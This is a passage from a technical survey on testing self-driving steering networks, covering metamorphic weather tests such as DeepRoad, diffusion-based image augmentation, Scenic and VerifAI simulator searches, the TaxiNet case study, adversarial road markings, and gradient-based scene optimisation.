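Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic. Its fog resembled smoke over a dimmed picture, whereas real fog thickens with distance, and its rain was a set of lines. They argued that with such images, a tester can't tell whether the network or the test is at fault. They also wanted to include snow, which changes the look of the road and the trees in different ways and is hard to produce with a filter.

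DeepRoad changes the weather in road images with UNIT, an image translation method that trains on two unpaired collections of pictures, here sunny road images from Udacity and snowy frames from YouTube videos. For each collection, UNIT trains one network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and another that turns such a list back into a picture. Training pushes both compressing networks to use the numbers in the same way, so that a sunny street and a snowy street with the same layout get nearly the same list. Compressing a sunny image with the sunny network and rebuilding it with the snowy one then gives the same street in snow. UNIT also trains networks to tell real pictures from generated ones, and it trains the networks that rebuild pictures to produce images that will be classified as real. Training also penalises UNIT if translating an image to snow and back does not restore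 the original.

Zhang and colleagues used only two YouTube videos, taking 1,000 frames of snow from one that lasted 29 minutes and 1,000 frames of rain from one that lasted over an hour. They removed frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen. "Snow" in DeepRoad therefore means roughly what snow looked like on one recorded drive.

Unlike DeepTest, DeepRoad compares the network's two outputs directly and reports an inconsistency if they differ by more than a fixed number of degrees, which is the same for every network. Zhang and colleagues tested three entries from the Udacity contest: Chauffeur, Autumn and Rwightman.

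| Weather and network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

They had two Udacity test recordings, with 15,212 and 5,614 images, but do not state which one they used for each type of weather. If the rain tests used the shorter one, Autumn failed on 94% of its images, and Chauffeur and Rwightman each failed on about 12% at a tolerance of 10 degrees. At 40 degrees, Chauffeur still has 71 failures and Rwightman has none, so here too, how similar two networks look depends on the tolerance.

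All 5,279 inconsistencies in Autumn's row for rain exceed 40 degrees, although the Udacity angles run only to 25 degrees on either side. A network that steers nearly straight in clear weather can't move by 40 degrees without leaving that range. The result looks much more like a single breakdown that affected almost every image, or a fault in the test set-up, than 5,279 separate mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. It seems at least as likely that the altered images introduced false motion. Autumn's input is optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, rather than the images themselves. DeepRoad translates each frame separately, so if the synthetic rain or snow changes from one frame to the next, the optical flow includes motion that never happened. Rambo, which made many errors in fog in DeepTest, also works on differences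 between consecutive frames. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, the two largest sets of failures in these studies come mainly from how the testers made the images.

In a longer version of the paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UNIT may drop trees or cars from a scene, which would undermine the relation. They also add a check that measures how far an image lies from the network's training images. With a suitable threshold, the check would have rejected all the rainy images in a sample of real ones, 85% of the snowy images and 21% of the sunny ones. A car with this check would therefore have prompted the driver to take over in most of the conditions that DeepRoad tests.

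### Diffusion models as a source of test images

A diffusion model creates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, and a line of text can guide the result. A tester no longer needs a video of every kind of weather, since the words "dust storm" may be enough. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of using such models:

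- Instruction editing gives the model an image and a command, such as changing the season to autumn. The model may redraw everything, including the road.
- Inpainting keeps every pixel of the road, which the simulator can identify exactly, and redraws only the surroundings.
- Inpainting with refinement then adds noise to the whole inpainted picture and redraws it, using a map of the original edges to hold the road in place. This blends the old and new parts better.

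They excluded rain and snow because a slippery road may call for different steering. This reasoning conflicts directly with DeepRoad's relation, which requires the steering angle to stay the same in rain and snow.

A second network then compared the shape of the road before and after the alteration, and rejected any image whose similarity score was below 0.9 out of 1. Baresi and colleagues showed 108 pairs of images to people and got a clear verdict on 87. The network had passed 51 of these, and people thought the road was different in 3 of those 51. It had also rejected 16 images that people found acceptable.

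Baresi and colleagues departed most from DeepTest and DeepRoad by letting the steering network drive a car in the Udacity simulator. Their program altered each camera image before the network received it, and the network's output steered the car. They counted leaving the lane or hitting something as a failure, so they did not have to choose a tolerance in degrees for the steering angle. Diffusion models take about one to two seconds per image, and consecutive frames may look quite different, so they trained a smaller network for each condition to imitate the diffusion model's output. This network took 12 milliseconds per image and gave steadier results from frame to frame.

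They tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer network based on a vision transformer, in nine conditions ranging from sunny weather to dust storms. In 108 drives they counted 600 failures:

| Method | Images the road check rejected | Failures in 36 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, whose images people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that this lack of realism may have misled the networks. The 97 failures under plain inpainting are better evidence, because that method leaves the road untouched and changes only scenery that a lane-keeping network should ignore.

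They also report that their images revealed 20 times as many failures as the simulator's built-in conditions, which produced 31. Part of this difference is probably due to a larger number of drives. In the conditions closest to the training data (sunny, summer and afternoon), the altered images caused no more failures than the built-in ones. The method also worked on InterFuser, a larger system that uses three cameras and a laser scanner. In another simulator, CARLA, InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles on altered images, but did neither on the originals.

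Later work applies diffusion models in simpler ways. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion XL to alter images for a DAVE-2 network, and keeps them close to the originals by setting the strength to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Constant Eye* (2026) relies on written prompts and tests planners, which output a path for the car. When the images changed in style, its diffusion-based planner produced widely scattered paths. Another planner often gave high scores to unsafe paths, but a version of it with features from a large pretrained vision model still picked good ones. Some of the prompts test a driving system more fairly than others. Dawn light is a reasonable test, but the heavy snow prompt specifies snow-covered ground, which may hide the lane markings, and another prompt specifies the look of a faded vintage photograph,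 which no working car camera produces.

### Relations that require a change

A network that always steered straight ahead, whatever the camera showed, would pass every test described so far that compares its output before and after an alteration. This is a practical concern for larger models. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on clear scenes converted to fog, rain or snow. The driving decision ought to change with the weather in these tests, but the models often kept the same one. Under a relation like DeepRoad's, those unchanged decisions would count as passes.

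The two demands are compatible if the relation specifies which output it concerns. In fog, a car should usually slow down but keep following the same road. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses both kinds of relation. A car should slow down when day turns to night, but its steering should not change when other vehicles are added to a scene in which it is avoiding an obstacle. Writing such relations by hand takes time, so Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, use language models to extract them from local traffic rules and pick a suitable one for each recorded scene.

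A similar relation exists for steering alone: if a tester mirrors the image, the angle should change sign. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation, along with others for reduced brightness, higher contrast, noise and blur, to monitor a network while it drives. Suppose that a network steers 2 degrees too far left on every image. Its angle hardly changes when the image gets darker, so the brightness relation misses the fault. On a straight road, however, it steers 2 degrees left on both the original and the mirrored image. The mirrored angle should be 2 degrees right, so the mismatch is 4 degrees. *MARMOT* sets the alarm level in proportion to the largest mismatch on the training data, instead of fixing a tolerance in advance, and combines the scores of several frames so that a single odd frame is less likely to trigger the alarm.

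### Thresholds for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models turn images and written instructions into movements. *Lost in Fog* (2026) examines driving models of this type under degraded camera images and uses the consistency of their written reasoning as an indicator of how far the planned path will stray. The fullest account of how testers set relations and thresholds for such models is *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (2026), in which Valle, Segura and colleagues tested five models that control robot arms on simulated tasks such as picking up an apple.

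Three of their relations require the arm's path to stay roughly the same when a synonym replaces the verb in the instruction, an irrelevant object appears near the target, or the light changes slightly. The other two require a different path. If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the arm should do something else or stay still. If the apple moves, the path should change roughly in proportion to how far it moved.

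Valle and colleagues use the Fréchet distance to compare two paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, both free to vary their speed but not to turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that is long enough for the whole walk. They chose thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres because these lay near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis.

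Unlike DeepTest and DeepRoad, their study has a known number of tests and an independent check. They started from 1,864 runs in which the arm had completed its task and made five altered versions of each, 9,320 in all. The simulator also checked whether the arm completed the task in each altered run, and the arm failed in 4,295 of them.

| Threshold | Runs that violated a relation | Share of task failures caught | Share of violations with a task failure |
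|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77%) | 85% | 51% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 59% | 56% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 33% | 62% |

Loosening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 metres made the relations miss more than half of the task failures they had caught, and violations became only slightly more likely to coincide with a task failure. Some violations without a task failure still matter, because a robot arm can finish its task after a collision or with an unstable grip. Valle and colleagues favour 0.2 metres as a compromise.

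The violation rates largely reflect the choice of thresholds. If a threshold is set at the 20th percentile of the distances, about 80% of them will exceed it, regardless of how good the models are. The observed rates of 77%, 48% and 25% are close to the 80%, 50% and 20% that thresholds at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles would produce by themselves. The match is not exact, partly because the relation for negated instructions counts a small distance as a violation. Percentile thresholds are more useful for comparing relations. At the 0.3-metre threshold, adding an irrelevant object caused the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

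## Searching weather, lighting and object positions in a simulator

Metamorphic tests alter a camera image after it has been taken, whereas a simulator can change the scene and render a new image. When a tester lowers the simulated sun, the shadows lengthen and the road darkens in the same image. A simulator also allows closed-loop tests, in which the network drives the simulated car and its steering affects the images it receives next.

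The tester describes each scene by a few scene parameters, which are human-readable numbers or choices. Falsification is an automated search for parameter values that make the car violate a stated requirement. Scenic and VerifAI, two tools from the University of California, do this together. Scenic is a language for describing scenes, and VerifAI is a toolkit that searches through them.

### Scoring a drive

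As Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues explain in *VERIFAI* (2019), the search runs in a loop:

1. A sampler chooses a value for every scene parameter.
2. The simulator builds the scene and runs it while the network drives.
3. A monitor compares the recorded drive with the requirement and gives it a score.
4. The sampler uses the score to choose the next set of values.

The loop treats the simulator and the network as black boxes. It uses only the input values and the resulting drive, so it needs no gradients or access to the network's weights.

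Suppose the car must always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If d(t) is its distance from the line at time t, the score is

ρ = min over t of (1.5 − d(t)),

which is the margin at the worst moment of the drive. A car that strays by at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that strays by 2 metres scores −0.5. A negative score means a violation. With a plain pass or fail, the sampler would have nothing to go on until it found its first failure, whereas ρ separates a narrow pass from a comfortable one. Researchers call ρ the robustness of the requirement, but it describes a single drive and should not be confused with adversarial robustness.

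### A lane-keeping scene in Scenic

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scenario language in which the user describes a range of sensible scenes, and a program draws individual scenes from that range. This avoids the many absurd scenes that would result from placing a dozen cars at random, with cars facing sideways or overlapping. The first version described still scenes. A longer paper, also called *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), added cars and pedestrians that act over time.

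A simplified program for a lane-keeping test might look like this:

```
param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town01'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
param weather = {'sun_altitude_angle': VerifaiRange(5, 85),
                 'fog_density': VerifaiRange(0, 60)}

behavior DriveWithNetwork():
    while True:
        take SetSteerAction(networkSteering()), SetThrottleAction(0.4)

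ego = new Car with behavior DriveWithNetwork()
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
new Car right of spot by VerifaiRange(0, 1),
    with regionContainedIn None
require (distance from ego to spot) > 15
```

The first three lines load a town from the CARLA simulator and the definitions of its roads, kerbs and cars. The next line selects VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler. The weather lines put the sun between 5 and 85 degrees above the horizon and the fog density between 0 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. A full program would also fix the values of the remaining weather settings. CARLA's source code lists 14 weather settings in total, including wind, wetness and dust.

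`VerifaiRange` marks a value that the search controls. With `Range(5, 85)` instead, Scenic would choose the sun's height at random, regardless of the scores.

The `behavior` block connects the network to the car. At each time step (0.1 seconds by default), it calls `networkSteering`, a function the tester has written to run the network on the latest camera image. The block then applies the resulting steering and holds the throttle steady.

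The `ego` line creates the test car. Since it gives no position, Scenic puts the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The next line picks a random point on a kerb that is visible from the test car. The parked car is placed up to one metre beyond that kerb, so it never blocks the lane and a good lane-keeping network should drive past it without reacting. Scenic normally keeps cars on the road, but `regionContainedIn None` lifts that rule for the parked car.

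The last line rejects scenes in which the parked car starts less than 15 metres away. This `require` statement only restricts the scenes, and VerifAI's monitor checks the separate rule about staying near the centreline. Scenic draws scenes until one satisfies all the conditions, including built-in ones such as the rule that objects must not overlap. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, this took at most several hundred draws and a few seconds, much less time than a simulation takes.

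VerifAI chooses the sun, fog and offset in this program, and Scenic picks both cars' positions along the road at random. The same three values can therefore score well on one stretch of road and badly on another. A tester can fix the positions to get a more consistent score, but the results will then cover only one stretch.

### How VerifAI chooses the next scene

VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two samplers that don't use the scores, a random sampler and the Halton sampler. The Halton sampler covers the range evenly in a fixed order and is the default when a Scenic program passes values to VerifAI. For a single parameter, it tries the middle of the range first, then the quarters and the eighths, so the sun in the program above would stand at 45, 25, 65 and then 15 degrees. Other parameters follow similar sequences based on thirds, fifths and so on. The imaginary network fails only when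 the darkening, which ranges from 0 to 100, is between 42 and 47. The Halton sampler finds this failure on its 14th try, while random draws need 20 tries on average and sometimes many more.

The cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each parameter into equal buckets and at first samples them equally often. When a drive scores badly, the sampler raises the probability of the buckets that the drive's values came from, so the tests gradually concentrate where failures are common. The sampler may keep sampling around the first cluster of failures it finds and rarely test other conditions.

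Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, designed a bandit sampler to correct this. The name comes from a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown odds. For every parameter, the sampler picks the bucket with the largest value of

Q = μ + √(2 ln t / n),

where μ is the share of failures among the tests from that bucket so far, n is the number of those tests and t is the number of tests overall. Suppose that after 100 tests one bucket has produced 20 failures in 50 tries, and another has produced none in 5. The first gets 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and the second gets 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries the second again.

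The cross-entropy and bandit samplers both keep a separate record for each parameter, which makes some combinations hard to learn. If a network fails in low sun without fog and in high sun with dense fog, then low sun, high sun, no fog and dense fog all look equally bad. A sampler that favours all four will spend half its tests on the two harmless combinations. Bayesian optimisation avoids this by fitting one model of the score to all the parameters together, but it needs more computation per test.

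Viswanadha and colleagues compared the Halton, cross-entropy and bandit samplers in CARLA on seven traffic scenes, such as an oncoming car turning left across the test car's path. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and a drive failed if the test car's centre came within 5 metres of another vehicle's. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer failures than the cross-entropy sampler, but its failures were more varied. It found more failures than the Halton sampler. The comparison left out Bayesian optimisation and plain random draws, which VerifAI also offers. Running five simulations at once multiplied the number of tests in the same time by 2.7 to 5.0, depending on the scene.

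In another experiment, the test car had to keep its distance from five other cars at a crossroads. The bandit sampler used information about which of the five distance requirements mattered most, and it found drives that broke all five. Viswanadha and colleagues also merged the five into one requirement that failed only when all of them did, and the cross-entropy sampler found no failures of this merged requirement. A drive that broke four of the five still counted as a pass, so the sampler received no signal that it was close to a failure.

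### TaxiNet

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. TaxiNet closely resembles a steering network. A neural network takes the image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A handwritten controller then uses these estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with Scenic and VerifAI in the flight simulator X-Plane.

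Boeing provided the network without saying which images it was trained on, so the testers did not know where to expect gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from the copy, which behaved much like the original.

They varied six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centreline | up to 8 m to either side |
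| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting direction | up to 30° off the centreline |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. The score for this requirement was the worst margin during the last 20 seconds.

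In more than 4,000 runs with randomly drawn values, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. Failures were so common that the testers didn't need an optimiser to find them. Explaining the failures was harder, and to do this the testers plotted the score against each parameter in turn.

The plot for distance along the runway showed similar performance everywhere except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off by about 30 metres. An airport map showed another runway crossing there, at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings. The plot for time of day showed consistent failures in the early morning, which the testers attributed to dim light.

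At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. (A sampler that keeps separate records for time and clouds would struggle with this pattern.) Brightness could not explain the afternoon failures, since the network did very well at noon. Comparing images from different hours, the testers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow much fainter.

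They tested this explanation by varying only the time of day, with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. The score fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows and stopped fluctuating without them. Few studies of steering failures establish a cause this well, because testers working with photographs can't remove a shadow and leave everything else unchanged.

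The testers also reran the failures with the true values in place of the network's two estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, which showed that the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

Retraining on images from the same range of scenes helped considerably:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
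| Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton draws from the Scenic program | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The new networks had an advantage over the original because their training images and tests came from the same or nearly the same Scenic program, while the original was trained on a different set of images. The Halton network's low rate of leaving the runway may also be partly due to chance, since the table compares only one trained network of each kind. Even the last network usually strayed several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the previous two along the rest of the runway.

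Fremont and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy sampler on the first retrained network. After about 1,200 runs, it was drawing 79% of its starting points from the tenth of the runway between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, so it had located the crossing without anyone looking at a plot.

Training on such failures worked badly. Adding 20% more ordinary images to the first retrained network's training set raised its success rate from 82% to 85%. Adding the same number of images from the sampler, which concentrated on failures, left the rate at 82%, and adding images of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

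### Black lines on the road

A simulator can also be used to test things that somebody might put on the road deliberately. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator. A human driver would take the lines for skid marks and ignore them. The main network they tested came with CARLA and had learned to imitate human driving. It takes the camera image, the speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs steering, throttle and brake.

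The search began with a grid of 375 pairs of parallel lines that varied in position, angle and gap. Right turns were much easier to disrupt than left turns or straight roads. The most damaging pairs on right turns had angles between 90 and 115 degrees, and a small gap worked slightly better than a large one.

A second paper by Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, let the two lines lie at different angles. This gave four parameters, a position and an angle for each line, while length, width and colour stayed fixed. A grid with the same spacing would need about 375 runs for one line, 1,440 for a parallel pair and 12,960 for two free lines. At the 20 to 40 seconds they report per run, the largest grid would take three to six days, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of around 45 days.

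They used Bayesian optimisation to get by with 1,000 runs. The first 400 used random lines. From these the program fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried pair of lines and also how uncertain the prediction is. It then chose each of the remaining 600 pairs to maximise the expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − best)],

where f(x) is the unknown score of the pair x and "best" is the highest score so far. (Here a high score means a strong effect on the car.) Suppose that the best score is 10. One candidate has a predicted score of 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a predicted score of 7 with a standard deviation of 4. The expected improvement is about 0.004 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so the program tries the second, although its predicted score is lower. After every run it refits the model. On all three kinds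 of road, this found more successful patterns in 1,000 runs than a grid or random search did.

The choice of score mattered a great deal. This table gives the share of the 600 guided runs in which the car failed to stay safely in its lane:

| Score to maximise | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles, in the direction of the intended crash | 82% | 1% | 28% |
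| Distance from the normal path | 35% | 76% | 43% |
| Sum of absolute differences from normal steering | 99.8% | 77% | 100% |

On a straight road, the sum of steering angles was nearly useless for pushing the car off the road, although it is the obvious choice. The network had learned to recover from disturbances, so after swerving one way it steered back, and the two movements cancelled in the sum. If the steering changes by +10 and then by −10, the plain sum is 0, while the sum of absolute differences is 20. These percentages don't measure how often a stray black line would cause trouble, because the program deliberately tested more and more lines like those that had already worked.

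In one right turn, the network's normal steering was +0.58, on a scale from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). With the black lines painted on the road, it became −0.18, and the car turned left into a collision. Boloor and colleagues traced the strongest activity in the network back to the pixels that caused it. These pixels lay along the double yellow line on the clean road and along the black lines on the altered one. The second pattern resembled that of an ordinary left turn, where the network follows the kerb and steers −0.24, so they concluded that the network probably responded to the lines as it would to a kerb. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one image of each kind, and they ran no test as direct as switching off the shadows for TaxiNet.

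They also tried to make the car take the wrong route at a junction without breaking any rule. This worked in up to 26% of runs when the car should have turned right and the lines were meant to send it straight. It never worked when the car should have gone straight and the lines were meant to send it left.

### What a search costs and what it leaves out

The main benefit of this kind of search is that it lists the causes of every failure in a form people can check. VerifAI produces a table with a column for each parameter, whereas DeepXplore produces a darkened image and the tester has to work out what went wrong. Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle, and let the search vary the vehicle's colour along with positions and speeds. They found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange.

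Searching in a simulator takes many hours. TaxiNet's first 4,000 runs amount to 33 hours of taxiing. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports over 27,000 runs, which took about 480 hours on a machine with one powerful graphics card. An average test took about 30 seconds in CARLA and more than five minutes in BeamNG, a simulator with more elaborate physics. The CARLA time is about the same as Boloor and colleagues needed per test in 2019, although the scenes and computers differ.

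SimFusion reduces the cost by running some tests in a simpler and faster simulator. It first runs a set of scenes in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict from the parameters whether the two will agree. In the search itself, it uses the simple simulator when the classifier is confident of agreement and the detailed one otherwise. Sorokin and colleagues tried this on two driving systems and three traffic scenes, and confirmed every failure in the detailed simulator:

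| Scene | Hours per search | Detailed simulator only | Simple simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 3 | 76 failures | 17 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 2.5 | 129 | 0 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6 | 16 | 6 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It also missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenes that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenes and 16% of the motorway scenes failed.

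A search over sun and fog would gain little from this method as it stands. The simple simulators save time partly by giving the driving system the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data. They don't render the camera images that a steering network takes as input and that fog would alter, so every test of such a network needs the full renderer.

The number of parameters limits the search more than the time per test does. SimFusion's three scenes have between 3 and 11 parameters, TaxiNet's has 6, and Boloor and colleagues' has 4. CARLA's weather settings alone would add as many as 14 more. Bayesian optimisation and the other samplers need far fewer runs than a grid, but they also need more data as parameters are added, so a tester limited to 1,000 runs has to decide in advance which few parameters to vary.

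That decision limits what the search can find. If the broken-down vehicle had always been blue, no sampler would have found the problem with orange. The TaxiNet study had no parameter for the shadow, and found it only because the time of day was a parameter and X-Plane happens to draw shadows. The simulator also limits the search. Fremont and colleagues started their range for rain at 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below about that level, so their 4,000 runs include no drizzle.

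## Using gradients to optimise scene parameters

Gradients could let a simulator search handle more scene parameters, provided that every step from the scene to the steering has a derivative.

A search for failures involves two separate choices: what to vary and how to pick the next values. A method can therefore use gradients and still be semantic, meaning that it varies things a person can name, although people often contrast the two. DeepXplore uses gradients to vary the pixels in a small rectangle. A tester without the network's weights could vary the same pixels by trying random patterns and keeping the best one. VerifAI varies scene parameters without gradients, so the remaining combination is to vary scene parameters with them. DeepXplore's brightness constraint comes close to this, since brightness is a single readable number, but it is much harder to differentiate an image with respect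 to fog, sun angle or the position of a car.

### The chain rule through a renderer

A differentiable renderer draws an image from scene parameters and also calculates how each pixel would change if each parameter changed slightly. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, set out how to combine one with a neural network. The renderer R turns the parameters θ into an image x = R(θ), and the network F turns x into an output. A loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is, for example how far the steering has moved from its normal value. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss for parameter k is

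∂ℓ/∂θₖ = Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂xᵢ) × (∂xᵢ/∂θₖ),

where the sum covers all pixels i. The network's backward pass gives the first factor, as in DeepXplore. The second factor has to come from the renderer.

Suppose fog of strength a mixes every pixel with a grey of 200, so the new value is (1 − a) × old + 200a. A lane-marking pixel of 230 then changes by −30 per unit of a, and a road pixel of 80 changes by +120. Suppose the steering moves 0.02 degrees to the right for each unit of added brightness in the marking pixel, and 0.01 degrees to the left for each unit in the road pixel. The slope of the steering angle with respect to a is −30 × 0.02 − 120 × 0.01 = −1.8, so raising a from 0 to 0.1 would turn the steering about 0.18 degrees to the left. For a real image, the same sum includes many thousands of pixels.

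With this formula, any gradient attack on pixels becomes an attack on scene parameters. The simplest version repeats the step

θ ← θ + α × sign(∂ℓ/∂θ),

which moves every parameter by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Scene parameters have different units, so one step size rarely suits them all. Jain and colleagues used 0.15 for the camera angle but 0.002 for the corner points that define an object's shape, and they picked these values by looking at many images and rejecting settings that made them unrealistic.

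### What blocks the gradient

Edges are the main mathematical obstacle. Suppose a black rectangle on the road grows wider until its edge passes the centre of a pixel on a white line. The pixel's value jumps from 230 to 20. Its derivative with respect to the width is zero before and after the jump, so a program that differentiates each pixel separately would return a gradient of zero, even though the width affects the image. The same happens wherever one object hides another. Redner, the ray tracer that Jain and colleagues used for single objects, handles this by sampling extra points along the edges.

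Discrete scene parameters have no gradient. The TaxiNet tests, for example, used six types of cloud, with no intermediate values between them. The tester has to run a separate search for each type or let a sampler choose the type.

The most common obstacle is a lack of suitable software. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) lists seven simulators and related tools, including CARLA, that run on Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. None of them provides derivatives. Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba do, but they don't simulate moving objects or complex weather.

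A tester can estimate gradients from any simulator by changing one parameter at a time and repeating the drive. With 35 parameters, each step takes 36 drives. A search of 250 steps would need 9,000 drives, or 75 hours at 30 seconds each. Researchers have therefore looked for differentiable substitutes for the renderer.

### Painted rectangles: GradOpt against Bayesian optimisation

The most direct comparison for driving comes from Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*. Several of them had worked on the earlier Bayesian optimisation search for black lines in CARLA. Their method, GradOpt, also searches for patterns on the road that push the car off its path, but it pastes the patterns into recorded images instead of rendering them.

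For each stretch of road they recorded three drives without any pattern. The network steered normally in one, and they added random nudges to the left in another and to the right in the last, because a real car would correct itself and see the pattern from slightly different positions. They also drove over calibration patterns to learn where each point on the road appears in each frame and how the simulator's lighting changes a painted colour. The value of a pixel with a rectangle added is then

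new pixel = (1 − V) × recorded pixel + V × (C × colour + b),

where V is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, with values in between at the boundary, and C and b describe the effect of the lighting. The colour enters this formula linearly, so its derivative is exact. For shape, the program draws the rectangle at two nearby settings, such as a slightly smaller and a slightly larger width, and uses the difference between the two images as the slope. This gets around the problem of the edge.

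GradOpt used 61 simulator runs, of which 36 were for calibrating positions, 22 for calibrating colours and 3 for recording. It then searched for 1,000 gradient steps, 250 from each of four random starts, without running the simulator again. Bayesian optimisation also had 1,000 steps, but each was a full drive in CARLA. Bayesian optimisation took 7 to 25 hours per scenario, while GradOpt took at most 2.5 hours.

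Yang and colleagues ran both methods on 40 scenarios and tested the resulting patterns in CARLA itself. They measured the average distance between the car's paths with and without the pattern. They also added other cars and pedestrians and scored infractions, giving 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. A black rectangle has four parameters (width, length, sideways position and rotation), and letting its colour vary adds three more.

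| Pattern | Parameters | Deviation, Bayesian | Deviation, GradOpt | Infractions, Bayesian | Infractions, GradOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 black rectangle | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| 1 coloured | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| 2 coloured | 14 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| 3 coloured | 21 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| 4 coloured | 28 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 3.79 | 6.35 |
| 5 coloured | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

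With one rectangle, GradOpt and Bayesian optimisation pushed the car about equally far. GradOpt did at least as well in 53% of scenarios with a black rectangle and in only 45% with a coloured one. The difference grew with the number of parameters, and with four rectangles GradOpt did at least as well in 90% of scenarios. Bayesian optimisation gained nothing from the extra rectangles, although hiding them under the first would always have reproduced the simpler pattern. It ran out of tests before it could make use of the larger search space.

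The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because GradOpt also used pasted images, which take little computation to produce, and extra recordings of nudged drives. When Yang and colleagues gave GradOpt only the normal drive, its deviation was still higher than that of Bayesian optimisation for every pattern, but its infraction score was lower for five of the six. So the gradient seems to explain most of the larger deviation, while the advantage in infractions depended on the nudged drives. Running Bayesian optimisation on the pasted images too would have helped, and would have taken far less computation than 1,000 drives in CARLA.

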